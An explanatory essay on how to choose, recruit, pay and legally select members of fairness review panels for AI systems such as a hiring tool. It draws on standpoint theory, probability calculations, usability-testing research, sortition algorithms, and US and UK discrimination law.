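Critics have objected that standpoint theory treats all members of a group as alike. Collins expected Black women to share some perceptions, but also wrote that class, region, age and sexual orientation shape how they experience and express them. Tilton and Toole describe a more recent answer, that people have to earn a standpoint by working out with others what their experiences have in common. The trans travellers who compared their airport searches did something like this.

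An experiment that Stinson and Vlaad cite suggests that lived experience does not guarantee insight into bias. It tested how well programmers could build an unbiased algorithm. Women and programmers from ethnic minorities showed no less bias than the others, but different demographic groups had different biases. This is a reason to recruit panelists from different groups, but not to assume that any one of them will spot the problem.

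The idea that people earn a standpoint makes standpoint theory more plausible but harder to test. If a disabled panel member misses a harm to disabled people, a defender can always say she had not yet earned the standpoint. Organisers can best use the theory to decide where to look for questions, but they can't use it to predict whether a particular candidate will ask good ones.

### Who reaches the room

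The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, objects to how people apply standpoint theory. He describes a journalist, Helen, who offered him her idea for an article because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the sort of poor community Helen had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

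Táíwò describes how he came to join such conversations. His parents could move to the United States partly because immigration law favoured skilled workers, and their education and income helped him get into advanced classes at school and then into university. He argues that people often get into influential conversations because they differ from the people others expect them to represent. Deferring to them can give more influence to a group's most advantaged members while everyone believes they are listening to its least advantaged.

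The objection applies to both main studies. The participants in the DisaBench workshops came from a disability employee network, so they probably had jobs. People whom hiring software keeps out of work would be hard to find there. In the guideline experiment, the patient representatives wanted to know their diagnosis, but the advocate warned the group that "Not everybody takes that position of wanting to know."

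Some evidence also suggests that organisers infer experience from identity. For *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse, Young and colleagues surveyed, interviewed and observed people at three AI conferences. Many researchers of colour said that other attendees assumed they represented vulnerable communities, whatever their expertise. On one panel, a moderator reportedly asked the speakers of colour only about race. The study doesn't measure how often this happens, and it covers conferences rather than fairness reviews. But a recruiter could easily make the same mistake with the Deaf engineer.

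In *Why You Ought to Defer* (2022), the philosophers Pearlman and Williams argue that when members of a marginalised group describe their experience of marginalisation, people normally have a duty to believe them and act accordingly. In one of their examples, a non-binary person says that marking gender-neutral toilets with pictures of mermaids and aliens is harmful. Pearlman and Williams think the listener should accept this even without hearing any reasons.

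The case for deference is strong when a panel member describes her own experience. If she says that a reply made her feel pitied, her colleagues have no good reason to argue. The case is weaker when she says that disabled people in general would feel pitied. DisaBench's annotators often disagreed about this, and a rule of deference doesn't help a panel decide which of two disabled people to believe.

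Tilton and Toole propose that listeners give such testimony special weight but also try to understand it. Someone who accepts that the toilet signs are harmful without understanding why will struggle to recognise the next case or explain the problem to a colleague. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that the belief that outsiders can't understand oppression gives them an excuse for ignorance and silence. She argues, for example, that men can achieve feminist standpoints. The other members of a panel should therefore ask why a reply seems pitying and look for the same fault elsewhere, rather than leave every disability question to the disabled member.

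A survey can help check whether panel members' views are typical. *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles* (Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the guideline experiment, compared the views of 107 patients, carers and advocates with those of 114 clinicians. The patient group considered it extremely important for the guideline to cover people without symptoms, while physicians gave this low priority. The survey supported the four representatives' priorities, and the final questions included people without symptoms despite professionals' objections during a public consultation.

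The survey was a useful check, but it was not independent. The four representatives were among the 107 respondents, and most of the others came through dementia, patient engagement and survey organisations, so they may have been atypical in some of the same ways as the representatives.

Táíwò's own solution is to change who works together, and his example is Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water supply in 2014, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling water, while the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. The residents distributed sample kits to neighbours and worked with scientists whose laboratories could test for lead. Together, the residents' knowledge of the water and the scientists' tests discredited the agency's report. The official who oversaw the change in water supply was African American, like many of the residents, but this shared identity had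 not protected them.

For each experience on their list, organisers can ask what might keep people with that experience off the panel. A current employee whom the hiring tool once rejected would meet the criterion in the table, but that person has since found work. If the review is about people the tool shuts out, at least one seat should go to someone who is still looking for a job.

### What AIDS activists learned and taught

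AIDS research in the late 1980s is a well-known example of lived experience changing technical work. As Stinson and Vlaad recount, many researchers wanted drug trials with rigid standards and controlled conditions. Activists objected that people were dying every day and needed widely available treatments. They pressed for more practical trials that would answer the questions patients and doctors faced.

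The activists knew from their own communities how AIDS was spreading. They also learned medical vocabulary, attended specialist conferences and joined debates that researchers were already having. Together, the activists and researchers developed a new approach to clinical trials. Stinson and Vlaad call the result emergent expertise, meaning knowledge that a group produces together and that no member had alone.

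They list four conditions for an expert panel: some members need technical expertise, some need relevant lived experience, some need a degree of both, and the members must talk to one another across these differences. Putting technical experts in a room with people who have lived experience is not enough.

This single success doesn't show how often such collaborations work or how much technical knowledge the second group needs. Stinson and Vlaad think that AI developers may ignore people without technical knowledge, because the field places little value on other kinds. But they describe psychiatric research in which patients contributed without specialist training. These patients drew clinicians' attention to the symptoms and side effects that most disrupted their lives, which were not always the hallucinations that doctors were trying to treat.

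Learning the technical language can also make a member less typical. An activist who can debate trial design with a virologist has an education that most patients lack. A panel can reduce this problem by including people both with and without technical knowledge, such as the Deaf engineer and the forklift driver on the hiring panel. The driver can describe a late-night rejection that came within minutes, and the engineer would know to ask for the system's log, which might show whether anyone had opened his application.

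## How many seats, and what recruiting by chance leaves out

The list of people the hiring panel could use is now long, and includes a lawyer, a psychologist, Deaf applicants, older women and people the tool has rejected. A panel of reasonable size can turn out varied even if the organiser doesn't use the list, as the Google panel did, but it can also fail to. A short calculation shows how often that would happen.

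### The chance of missing a group

Suppose the organisers fill nine seats by drawing names at random from a large pool of willing candidates. In this invented pool, 13% of people are Black, 16% are disabled, and 5% have received a rejection from the tool. If a group makes up share $p$ of the pool, each draw misses it with probability $1 - p$, so a panel of $n$ members has nobody from the group with probability:

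$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - p)^n$$

| Group | Share of pool | Chance that nine seats include nobody | Seats for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 13% | 29% | 22 |
| Disabled people | 16% | 21% | 18 |
| People the tool has rejected | 5% | 63% | 59 |

Panels with only one member from a group are also common. Another 38% of panels would have exactly one Black member, so 67% would have fewer than two. If the three characteristics are independent, only 21% of panels would include all three groups.

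Adding seats is an inefficient way to include a rejected applicant. It takes 59 random draws to be 95% sure of including one, while an organiser who deliberately recruits a rejected applicant needs only one seat.

### Why an organiser's contacts are worse than a random draw

Few organisers choose panellists at random. Bennett and colleagues advise AI developers who have no social scientists on hand to use their wider professional networks. This is a sensible way to find an epidemiologist, but it leaves out anyone outside those networks. If a group makes up 13% of the qualified people but only 4% of the organiser's contacts, a panel of nine chosen at random from those contacts has a 69% chance of including no one from the group, compared with 29% if it were drawn from all the qualified people.

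The 4% is an illustration, since estimates of how similar people are to their contacts vary with the kind of relationship. The polling organisation PRRI (2022) asked Americans to name up to seven people with whom they discussed important matters. Only 2% of the people White Americans named were Black, compared with 11% for Americans as a whole. Education made little difference. In PRRI's *Mapping Americans’ Core Friendship Networks*, 68% of White graduates and 66% of White non-graduates named only White people. But about half of the people in these networks were immediate family, who should not be recruited to a review panel. Contacts at work are more mixed. According to Brookings' *Interracial cooperation in the United States*, 80% of American workers have a colleague of another race and 48% have a boss of another race.

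Journal editors are a closer comparison because they choose experts to review papers. Helmer, Schottdorf and colleagues (2017), in *Gender bias in scholarly peer review*, studied 9,000 editors and 43,000 reviewers. Women were 27% of the reviewers that men appointed and 33% of those that women appointed. Both men and women appointed their own gender more often than they would have if gender had played no part. This preference was widespread among the male editors, but a small number of the female editors accounted for most of it in their group. At these rates, a man filling nine seats would appoint no women about 6% of the time, and a woman about 3% of the time. *Gender imbalances in the editorial activities of a selective journal* found a similar preference in 14 of 18 disciplines, so the preference does not just reflect men working in fields with few women.

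Race may matter more than gender in some professional networks. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, mapped who had written papers with whom among US computer science faculty. White, East Asian and Indian researchers each worked with their own group more than chance would predict, but gender had no such effect. Researchers from the remaining racial groups, who made up 13% of the faculty, had fewer collaborators and were further from everyone else in the network. An organiser who started with co-authors and worked outwards would therefore tend to reach these researchers late. Writing a paper together is a much bigger commitment than joining a panel, though, so invitations may be less skewed.

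Asking the first members to suggest others can make the problem worse. *A Social Network Analysis of Occupational Segregation* (2020) reviews evidence that both men and women tend to refer people of their own sex. However, *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) cites evidence that people hired through referrals are more productive and stay longer. An organiser can keep these advantages by changing who makes the first suggestions. A Deaf member, for example, probably knows more Deaf candidates than the lawyer does.

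Recruiting in clusters also raises the risk of a panel with no Black member, even if the organiser's contacts are representative on average. Suppose the organiser picks three people from each of three workplaces, and that Black people make up 52% of the staff at a quarter of workplaces and none at the rest, so the average is still 13%. The panel would have no Black member 47% of the time.

Random invitations do not solve this, because people choose whether to reply. For the Brookings study, the polling company Gallup mailed survey invitations to 100,000 addresses and got replies from an estimated 9% of White households and 2% of Black households. At those rates, in a town where 13% of households were Black and the rest White, only about 3% of the replies would come from Black households.

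### How many readers it takes to catch a problem

A panel can include the right person and still miss the problem. Only one in five of the experts who checked Med-PaLM 2's false claim about skin thickness reported bias. If each qualified reader independently catches a problem with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ readers catches it is:

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each reader has a one-in-five chance of finding the problem, the chance that at least one reader finds it is 67% with five readers and 87% with nine. Reaching 95% takes 14 readers. The one-in-five rate comes from a single question and ten raters, so these figures are only a rough guide.

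The two formulas can be combined. Suppose only people the tool has rejected can notice a certain fault in its rejection emails, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. If nine seats are filled at random from the pool, each has a 5% chance of going to a rejected applicant, and so a 1% chance of going to someone who finds the fault. The panel would then find it 9% of the time. One seat reserved for a rejected applicant gives a 20% chance on its own, two give 36% and three give 49%.

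Reserving one seat for a larger group may not help on this measure. If only Black members would notice a fault, a panel of nine drawn at random from the same pool would find it 21% of the time. That is slightly more often than a panel with one reserved seat, because some random panels have two or three Black members. Reserving a seat is still much better than choosing from the organiser's contacts. If 4% of those contacts are Black, the panel would find the fault only 7% of the time.

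Improving each reader's chance of catching a fault can also help more than adding readers. A member who had time to read carefully and caught the fault half the time would do as well as three members together who each caught it one time in five. The Med-PaLM 2 experts worked quickly, so more time may have helped them catch more.

### The five-user rule in usability testing

The detection formula is well known in usability testing, where researchers watch people use a product and note where they run into trouble. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, reported that one tester typically reveals 31% of a design's problems, so five should find about 85%. Nielsen recommended splitting a budget for 15 testers into three rounds of five, with repairs between rounds, because a repair can fail or introduce a new fault.

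Later tests showed that five testers are not reliably enough. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) drew random sets of testers from a group of 60. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. Every set of ten found at least 80%, and every set of 20 at least 95%. The review *Usability testing* (2010) describes a study in which 49 people tried to buy things on four websites. The first five found only 35% of the problems. This implies that each tester finds about 8% of the problems, so finding 85% would take more than 20 people.

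The formula also treats all testers and all problems as alike. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* criticises the formula's assumptions about individual differences and finds that the formula can predict the number of problems reasonably well while giving a misleading picture of their frequency and severity.

An average catch rate is misleading when some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of the hiring tool's faults are obvious and half are obscure, and each reader has a 38% chance of catching any given obvious fault and a 2% chance of catching any given obscure one. The average is 20%, so the formula predicts that five readers will find 67% of the faults and 14 readers 96%. But five would find 50% and 14 only 62%, because the later readers mostly find the obvious faults again.

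Differences between readers matter most when everyone in a group misses the same problem. If hearing people never notice that the tool misreads some Deaf applicants' speech, 14 hearing readers will miss it just as one would. Nielsen wrote that the formula holds only for comparable users, and recommended at least three testers from each group when a product has three or more distinct groups of users. This is a reasonable starting point for a fairness panel, but three members from each of six groups would take 18 seats unless some people belonged to more than one group.

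Organisers could run a pilot to estimate their own readers' catch rate, but the result will probably be too high. Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*, explain that the simplest estimate counts only the problems somebody found. If five readers each find one different problem, the estimate is 20%, the lowest possible with five readers, even if they all missed a hundred others. A safer pilot would test readers on problems the organisers already know about.

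### Working a small panel through quotas

Since chance is unreliable, organisers can set quotas, which are minimum or maximum numbers of members who meet each requirement. They first need a matrix showing which candidate meets which requirement. Suppose five people have volunteered for a small panel on the hiring tool, and the panel needs at least one lawyer, one Deaf person, and two people the tool has rejected.

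| Candidate | Lawyer | Deaf | Rejected by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment lawyer | ✓ | | |
| Software engineer | | ✓ | |
| Deaf job seeker | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Forklift driver | | | ✓ |
| Recent graduate | | | ✓ |

The quotas add up to four places but the panel has only three seats, so one person has to fill two of them. The lawyer must have a seat, and the other two members must be people the tool has rejected. One of those two must also be Deaf, so the Deaf job seeker takes the second seat. The third can go to the driver or the graduate, but not the engineer. Only two of the ten possible panels meet the quotas, and if the Deaf job seeker drops out, none do.

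A fourth seat makes this much easier. The lawyer can now join any three of the other four candidates, so four of the five possible panels meet the quotas. If the organisers choose one of these at random, everyone except the lawyer has a 75% chance of a seat. The person left out can also replace any member except the lawyer. A candidate who fills two quota places saves a seat, but the panel loses both places if that person leaves. Large panels have the same problem, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes a selection method that allows for dropouts while keeping people's chances as equal as possible.

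A stratified lottery is an alternative to quotas. The organisers divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw a set number of names from each. This works well if the groups do not overlap, as with three age bands. But the Deaf job seeker belongs to two groups, so the organisers would need separate strata for Deaf people the tool has rejected, Deaf people it has not rejected, and so on. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 strata. Quotas avoid this by letting one person count towards several requirements. Setting a quota for every intersectional group brings back the same difficulty, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out, so it is better to set quotas only for combinations that matter to the system under review.

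### Algorithms for citizens' assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have the same problem on a larger scale. An assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen partly by lottery, who discuss a public question such as climate policy. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) describe how organisers invite thousands of people at random, of whom typically 2% to 5% reply. Organisers then use quotas to correct for groups that are overrepresented among the volunteers, such as graduates.

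Finding a panel that meets all the quotas can be difficult even for a computer. An older algorithm, LEGACY, added one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. It usually found a panel, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat, mostly people with several characteristics that were common in the pool.

Flanigan and colleagues developed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to make volunteers' chances of selection more equal. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas and assigns each one a probability in a lottery. It sets the probabilities to make the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The algorithm adds panels until no other panel would improve the result, then draws one panel from the lottery.

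In one assembly, 250 people volunteered for 20 seats, so the average chance of being chosen was 8%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.17% under LEGACY and 4% under LEXIMIN. In another assembly, with 70 volunteers for 24 seats, the lowest chance was about 15% under LEGACY and 20% under LEXIMIN. The difference was smaller because the quotas ruled out few panels. The choice of algorithm therefore matters most when the quotas are hard to meet.

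LEXIMIN can be manipulated. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) warns that volunteers who guess which identities are scarce can falsely claim them and raise their chance of selection, in some cases to 100%. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes the simpler principle of choosing as randomly as possible among the panels that meet the quotas. Large assemblies need a specialized algorithm to do this, but for a fairness panel with 20 candidates for nine seats, a laptop can list every possible panel, discard those that break a quota and pick one of the rest at random.

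Equal chances of being selected matter less for a fairness panel than for a citizens' assembly, which gets part of its legitimacy from the lottery. Nobody should choose the panel's only lawyer by lot if one candidate knows far more employment law than the others. But a lottery works well for choosing between the forklift driver and the graduate, because it stops the organisers from picking whoever seems most like them.

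### When nine seats are too few

Suppose the organisers of the full hiring panel have nine seats and write down everything they want:

| Requirement | Members wanted | After cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Employment lawyer | 1 | 1 |
| Psychologist | 1 | 1 |
| User researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected by the tool in the past year | 3 | 2 |
| Deaf | 2 | 2 |
| Woman over 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 1 |
| Speaks English as a second language | 2 | 1 |
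| Has applied for jobs after a year or more as a carer | 2 | 1 |
| **Total places** | **16** | **12** |

If the three specialists meet none of the other requirements, six seats remain for 13 places. Six people who each fill two places cover only 12, so the panel can't cover the original list unless somebody fills three. The organisers would be lucky to find even six people who each fill two. If three of them fill two places and the other three fill one, the panel covers nine places, and the organisers must give up the other four.

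Under the detection formula, with a catch rate of one in five, a group's first member adds 20 percentage points to the chance of finding a problem that only this group would notice, the second adds 16 and the third about 13. If the problems are equally serious, it makes sense when seats must be cut to give up the third rejected applicant first, then some of the second members, and a group's only member last.

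Organisers can decide which groups keep a second member by asking what a test could do instead. Engineers can submit matched CVs to measure whether the tool ranks Black applicants or people with career gaps lower, and use recordings to check how it scores different accents. The organisers might therefore keep one member for each of these groups, but two Deaf members and two older women. This judgement would be wrong if the main reason for the review was, say, the tool's treatment of Black applicants in video interviews.

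It is best to agree on the order in which requirements will be dropped before looking at the candidates, so that nobody drops one to make room for a favourite. Even a large pool may make this necessary. One of the assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had 825 volunteers for 75 seats, yet no panel could meet all of the organisers' exact targets. The organisers had ranked the targets, so the researchers could relax the least important one by as little as possible.

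People outside the panel can also do some of the work. A nine-seat panel has no room for fourteen readers from one group, but those readers could each rate the same rejection emails at home, as the image study's raters did for 30 groups. The panel could then use its meetings to discuss the emails those readers flagged.

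## Finding, selecting and paying members

Once the organisers of the hiring panel have decided which seats to fill, they need to find people who are eligible, willing and free to say what they think. They also have to decide what to pay members and check that the selection criteria are legal. The organisers of Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable have published an account of how they recruited and paid outside experts, though it covers non-experts in less detail.

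### How Google recruited its roundtable

Smith-Loud and colleagues identify the roundtable's host only as a "large tech firm", but Google Research (2023) describes the roundtable as its own. The Google team that set it up had three criteria for membership. Members had to do applied work on fairness or equity, they or their organisations had to be skilled at evidence-based analysis, and the group as a whole had to cover a wide range of disciplines or issues.

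The initial members worked on equity in education, mathematics and computer science, technology law, criminal justice, neighbourhood studies, economic development, health, and LGBTQ citizenship and disability. They were professors, researchers and directors of research or non-profit organisations. The organisers chose these fields because AI increasingly affected them and AI researchers had given them little attention.

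The requirement for analytical skill would exclude most of the people an AI system affects. Smith-Loud and colleagues say they wanted members with both lived experience and academic knowledge, but none of their three criteria requires lived experience. They also say they did not design the roundtable to capture users' experiences. This is reasonable for a panel that advises on many products, as long as nobody treats its members as a substitute for the people those products affect, such as rejected job applicants.

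The outside experts seem to have changed some of the questions Google's teams asked. For example, some teams wanted approval for methods of estimating users' demographics so they could test how well products worked for different groups. The experts replied that the deeper problem was whether people could trust a large technology company with such data, given how others had misused it. More accurate estimates would not have solved that problem.

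Google's approval process sometimes referred teams to the roundtable, but the roundtable had no formal place in that process and no veto, so its influence depended on persuading the teams. Smith-Loud and colleagues describe new ways of thinking and the kinds of changes teams might make, but they do not trace any particular product decision to a meeting.

Their evaluation is also not independent. Nine of its 17 authors worked at Google, and the other eight came from outside organisations involved in the roundtable. They reflected together on four years of meetings, and neither group had much reason to judge them unhelpful. An outside evaluator could have interviewed product teams that ignored the advice.

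### Companies that could not find the right people

In 2022, Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023). All 12 had asked users to help find bias in AI products, and all 12 said their methods could not recruit the right people, even when they knew which identities or expertise they wanted.

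Six practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or existing relationships with users. One worked for an American company that had few Asian employees and wanted people from Japan and South Korea to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree over its name. Another practitioner's team got stuck before inviting anyone, because the possible combinations of identities "blew up into a billion different categories".

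The interviews do not show how common the problem was across the industry. Deng and colleagues used much the same methods themselves, finding the practitioners through social media and their own contacts at large companies.

Later studies suggest that some groups have become easier to recruit. By 2025, the DIVE researchers could recruit raters for 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity through Prolific. Finding raters with fairly common identities in the United States and the United Kingdom now depends mainly on having the money to pay them.

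The same platform was less useful for a study that needed Hindi speakers with disabilities. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, used Prolific to find disabled people in the United States and India who could rate comments in English. For comments in Hindi, they recruited through personal contacts, disability organisations and social media, which looks much like what the practitioners described in 2022. The study had 130 participants in the United States and 45 in India, and the paper does not report whether equal numbers were intended.

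### Whom each recruiting channel leaves out

*Guidance for Inclusive AI* compares ways of reaching people. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaigners. The table adapts the guidance and adds paid survey platforms.

| Channel | Whom it reaches easily | Whom it tends to leave out | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional networks | Published experts and people at well-known institutions | Experts at lesser-known institutions or outside the US and UK, and people without professional jobs | Experts may hope for funding or access |
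| Community organisations | People the organisation already serves or represents | People who distrust it or have never heard of it | Its staff influence who gets an invitation |
| Employee groups | Staff who share an identity or interest | People with less money or education, and people out of work | Members may fear for their jobs |
| Paid survey platforms | Internet users in common demographic groups | People without a suitable device, spare time or the right language | Organisers may be unable to verify profiles |

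Combining recruitment channels only helps if they leave out different people. DisaBench recruited through an employee network, so adding a professional network would probably have brought in more people with jobs. A local Deaf club or a benefits advice centre would have been a better second channel.

Local groups can be harder to work with. Partnership on AI warns that an informal neighbourhood group may have no obvious person to contact, and that an established charity may not want to spend staff time on technology. Organisers should allow time for this, because if they have only two weeks to recruit, they will probably end up with people they already know.

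Recruitment for the hiring panel can be more direct, because the employers that use the tool have records of everyone it rejected and could invite a random sample. This would reach people with no connection to any charity or professional network, though it would miss applicants who gave up before submitting the form. Some people may also distrust an invitation from a company that has just rejected them. An independent organisation could run the selection and promise that taking part will not affect later applications.

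### Checking candidates and their conflicts of interest

Experience is often easier to check than identity. A candidate can show a dated rejection email, but Partnership on AI points out that organisers may be unable to verify someone's identity without breaking the law or invading their privacy. Asking a Deaf candidate for medical records would be intrusive and would not show whether she had used the tool. Organisers could instead ask her to describe what happened in the video interview, which would also show what she might contribute.

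Panel organizers should ask every candidate about jobs, grants, shares, consulting work and close relationships connected with the company under review. Employees may keep quiet to protect their careers, and relatives to protect a relationship. Academics may hope for research money. These ties don't always have to exclude someone. An engineer who built the tool is the best person to explain it, and can attend as a witness without a vote, like the data scientist in the loan example.

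A rejected applicant also has an interest, and may be angry with the company. Excluding him for that would make no sense, because the rejection is the reason for inviting him. If he is currently suing the company, however, he could gain money from the panel's findings, and the company's lawyers may object to showing him documents. The organisers could then give the seat to another rejected applicant and interview the one who is suing separately.

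The company also has a conflict of interest, which is easier to overlook. Partnership on AI notes that a company may avoid working with organisations that have criticised it in public. If the company chooses the members, it can fill every seat on the list and still exclude its best-informed critics. An outside organiser could make the final choice and, with the candidate's permission, publish the reasons for turning down anyone the company objected to.

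Partnership on AI's advice has a similar limitation. Park writes in *Guidance for Inclusive AI* that everyone on the task force behind it worked professionally in AI or digital technology, unlike many of the people it advises companies to consult. The guidance is still a sensible list of questions from experienced people. But the task force included an author of the practitioner interviews, and Park thanks an author of the roundtable's evaluation for her help, so the three sources are less independent than they appear.

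### Pay and expenses

The roundtable's members agreed on a pay model with Google meant to reflect their time and expertise and keep up with market rates, but Smith-Loud and colleagues do not publish the amounts. All 12 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study also paid the users who helped them. One team considered paying more for good feedback but dropped the idea because it could not define "good".

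Paying panel members for results is risky because someone who earns money for each problem has a reason to report weak ones. Members also have a reason to report few problems if they hope for another contract. The safest arrangement is to pay them for their time at a rate fixed in advance, whatever the panel concludes.

It is harder to decide whether everyone should get the same rate. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* suggests considering the purpose of the work, how active participants are and what expertise it requires. An employment lawyer can charge far more per hour than a forklift driver, but the driver is on the panel for knowledge the lawyer lacks. One solution is to pay everyone the same for panel meetings and give the lawyer a separate contract for any formal legal advice.

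Suppose the hiring panel holds five two-hour meetings, each with an hour of reading, so every member works 15 hours. At an invented rate of £60 an hour, each member earns £900 and all nine cost £8,100. The lawyer might accept £900 as a modest fee for interesting work.

The driver may keep much less of his £900. If he claims Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and has no work allowance, each pound of take-home earnings normally reduces his benefit by 55p, which could leave him only £405 better off. The organisers should recommend independent benefits advice before he agrees and pay him promptly, since he may not be able to wait three months for a large company to process an invoice.

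Expenses can also determine who takes part. Partnership on AI lists travel, childcare, interpreters, translation, accessible rooms, suitable computers and internet access. A separate budget should cover these costs. Otherwise, a Deaf candidate who needs sign language interpreters will look expensive, and the organisers will be tempted to choose somebody else.

### Confidentiality and distress

Companies usually want panel members to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable, because members may see unreleased products or other people's job applications. But a broad agreement could stop the driver from talking about his own rejections. Partnership on AI suggests considering whether people can take part without a formal agreement, and having a policy that protects them from retaliation if they expose a problem. A narrower agreement could list the confidential documents and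 state that members may still describe their own experiences and report suspected lawbreaking to a regulator.

Members also need to know how much power they will have. Partnership on AI says that affected communities would ideally be able to reject harmful technologies, but acknowledges that they usually cannot. If the panel can only advise, organizers should say so in the invitation. A candidate whom the tool has rejected nine times may not want to spend 15 hours giving advice that the tool's owner can ignore.

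The work can be upsetting, since a panel member may have to read insults about her disability or explain repeatedly why a reply is hurtful. Partnership on AI recommends mental health support after people take part, and asks whether they can withdraw their contributions even after the project ends. Sending candidates a few typical examples before they accept would also help, as would letting members skip an item without explaining why or losing pay. The organisers should bring in outside readers if one member would otherwise have to judge every offensive message about a group.

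### Selection under United States law

Panel members are often contractors rather than employees, which makes Section 1981 of the US civil rights code especially relevant. This law dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives people of all races the same right to make and enforce contracts. The Supreme Court ruled in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976) that it also protects White people. A paid seat normally involves a contract, so organisers who reserve such a seat for a Black member risk a lawsuit from anyone they turn away because of race.

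The Fearless Fund case shows how broadly a court may interpret the law. The fund ran a contest that gave $20,000 grants to small businesses owned by Black women. In June 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled 2–1 that the contest probably violated Section 1981. The majority rejected the fund's argument that the grants were charitable gifts, deciding that the contest was a contract because entrants gave something in return, such as permission to use their names and images. It also rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the fund's choice of whom to support, partly because the contest completely excluded business owners of other races.

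The decision was preliminary and binds federal trial courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The fund settled the case and closed the contest before any final judgment. But a paid panel member more clearly has a contract than someone who enters a grant competition, so reserving a seat by race looks hard to defend.

Section 1981 does not cover sex, age or disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people sue because they were treated worse for not being disabled, so reserving a seat for a disabled person is legally much safer than reserving one for a Black person. Federal age discrimination law also lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. Reserving a seat for a woman is riskier if she will be an employee rather than a contractor, because federal law prohibits sex discrimination in employment. Some state and city laws also protect contractors.

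Selecting for relevant experience is easier to defend. In its 2023 ruling against race-based university admissions, the Supreme Court said that universities could still consider how race had affected an applicant's life, if they tied this to something the applicant could contribute. That case was about admissions rather than contracts, but its distinction between race and experience is helpful here. The criterion "has received a rejection from this tool in the past year" is clearly relevant to the work, and people of any race can meet it.

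The Justice Department has taken a stricter view. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), the department's July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funds discourages using "lived experience" as a hiring criterion, even though the phrase sounds neutral. McGuireWoods' *DOJ Issues Guidance to Recipients of Federal Funding* says these recipients include most educational institutions, healthcare providers, and private employers with federal grants or contracts.

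The guidance treats such a criterion as unlawful if an organisation chooses it as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, or uses it to favour a group. It applies the same reasoning to recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial make-up. This could affect panel organisers who advertise only through organisations for Black professionals, even if anyone may apply.

Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) explains that the guidance is non-binding and gives the administration's view of the law. It still matters to companies that receive federal money. McGuireWoods notes that the department also planned to use the False Claims Act against unlawful diversity practices. Under that law, an organisation that knowingly makes false claims for public money can have to pay three times the government's losses. Such claims can include some false statements about following the law.

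A specific criterion is therefore safer than a general request for "lived experience". The organisers should record why the review needs that criterion and apply it equally to every candidate. They would be in legal trouble if their emails showed they had chosen it to get around the ban on selecting by race.

The law is less clear when race is relevant to the task. A panel reviewing how a tool treats Black applicants has a better reason to want a Black member than a company has to want a Black accountant. But federal employment law has no exception for jobs said to require a particular race, although it has a narrow one for sex, religion and national origin. The First Amendment might sometimes protect such a choice. In 2012 a federal court in Tennessee dismissed a race discrimination case about casting for *The Bachelor* because choosing the cast was part of the programme's expression. A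 fairness panel also expresses opinions, but a court may well not treat it like a television programme.

### Positive action in Britain and rules on identity data

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, allows some steps to help disadvantaged or underrepresented groups. Organisers who reasonably think that few Black people take part in fairness review panels could advertise through Black community groups or hold an information session for Black candidates. The steps must be proportionate to the problem.

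The Act is stricter about the final choice in recruitment. An organiser may prefer someone from an underrepresented group only if that person is as qualified as the other candidate, and may not have a policy of always preferring people from that group. The Act's definition of "employment" includes a contract to do work personally, so these limits may apply to a paid panel seat.

In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled that Cheshire Police had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a White heterosexual man who had done well at his interview. The force had treated 127 candidates who passed the interview as equally qualified and then favoured those from underrepresented groups. An organiser therefore can't declare everyone above a low pass mark equal and then choose by ethnicity. Some of the quotas in the previous section carry a similar legal risk, and are safer when they count relevant experience.

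The Act has two useful exceptions. It permits organisers to treat disabled people more favourably than non-disabled people, which makes the Deaf seat easier to justify, although someone with a different disability might still object. It also lets organisers require a member to belong to a particular group if the work genuinely needs it and the requirement is proportionate. Organisers could argue that this applies to a panel member who must judge how Black users experience a product, but they would need evidence that no fairer criterion would work.

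Organisers also have to protect the information they collect. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart give extra protection to data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and certain other matters. Organisations may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Only the ordinary rules cover age and gender.

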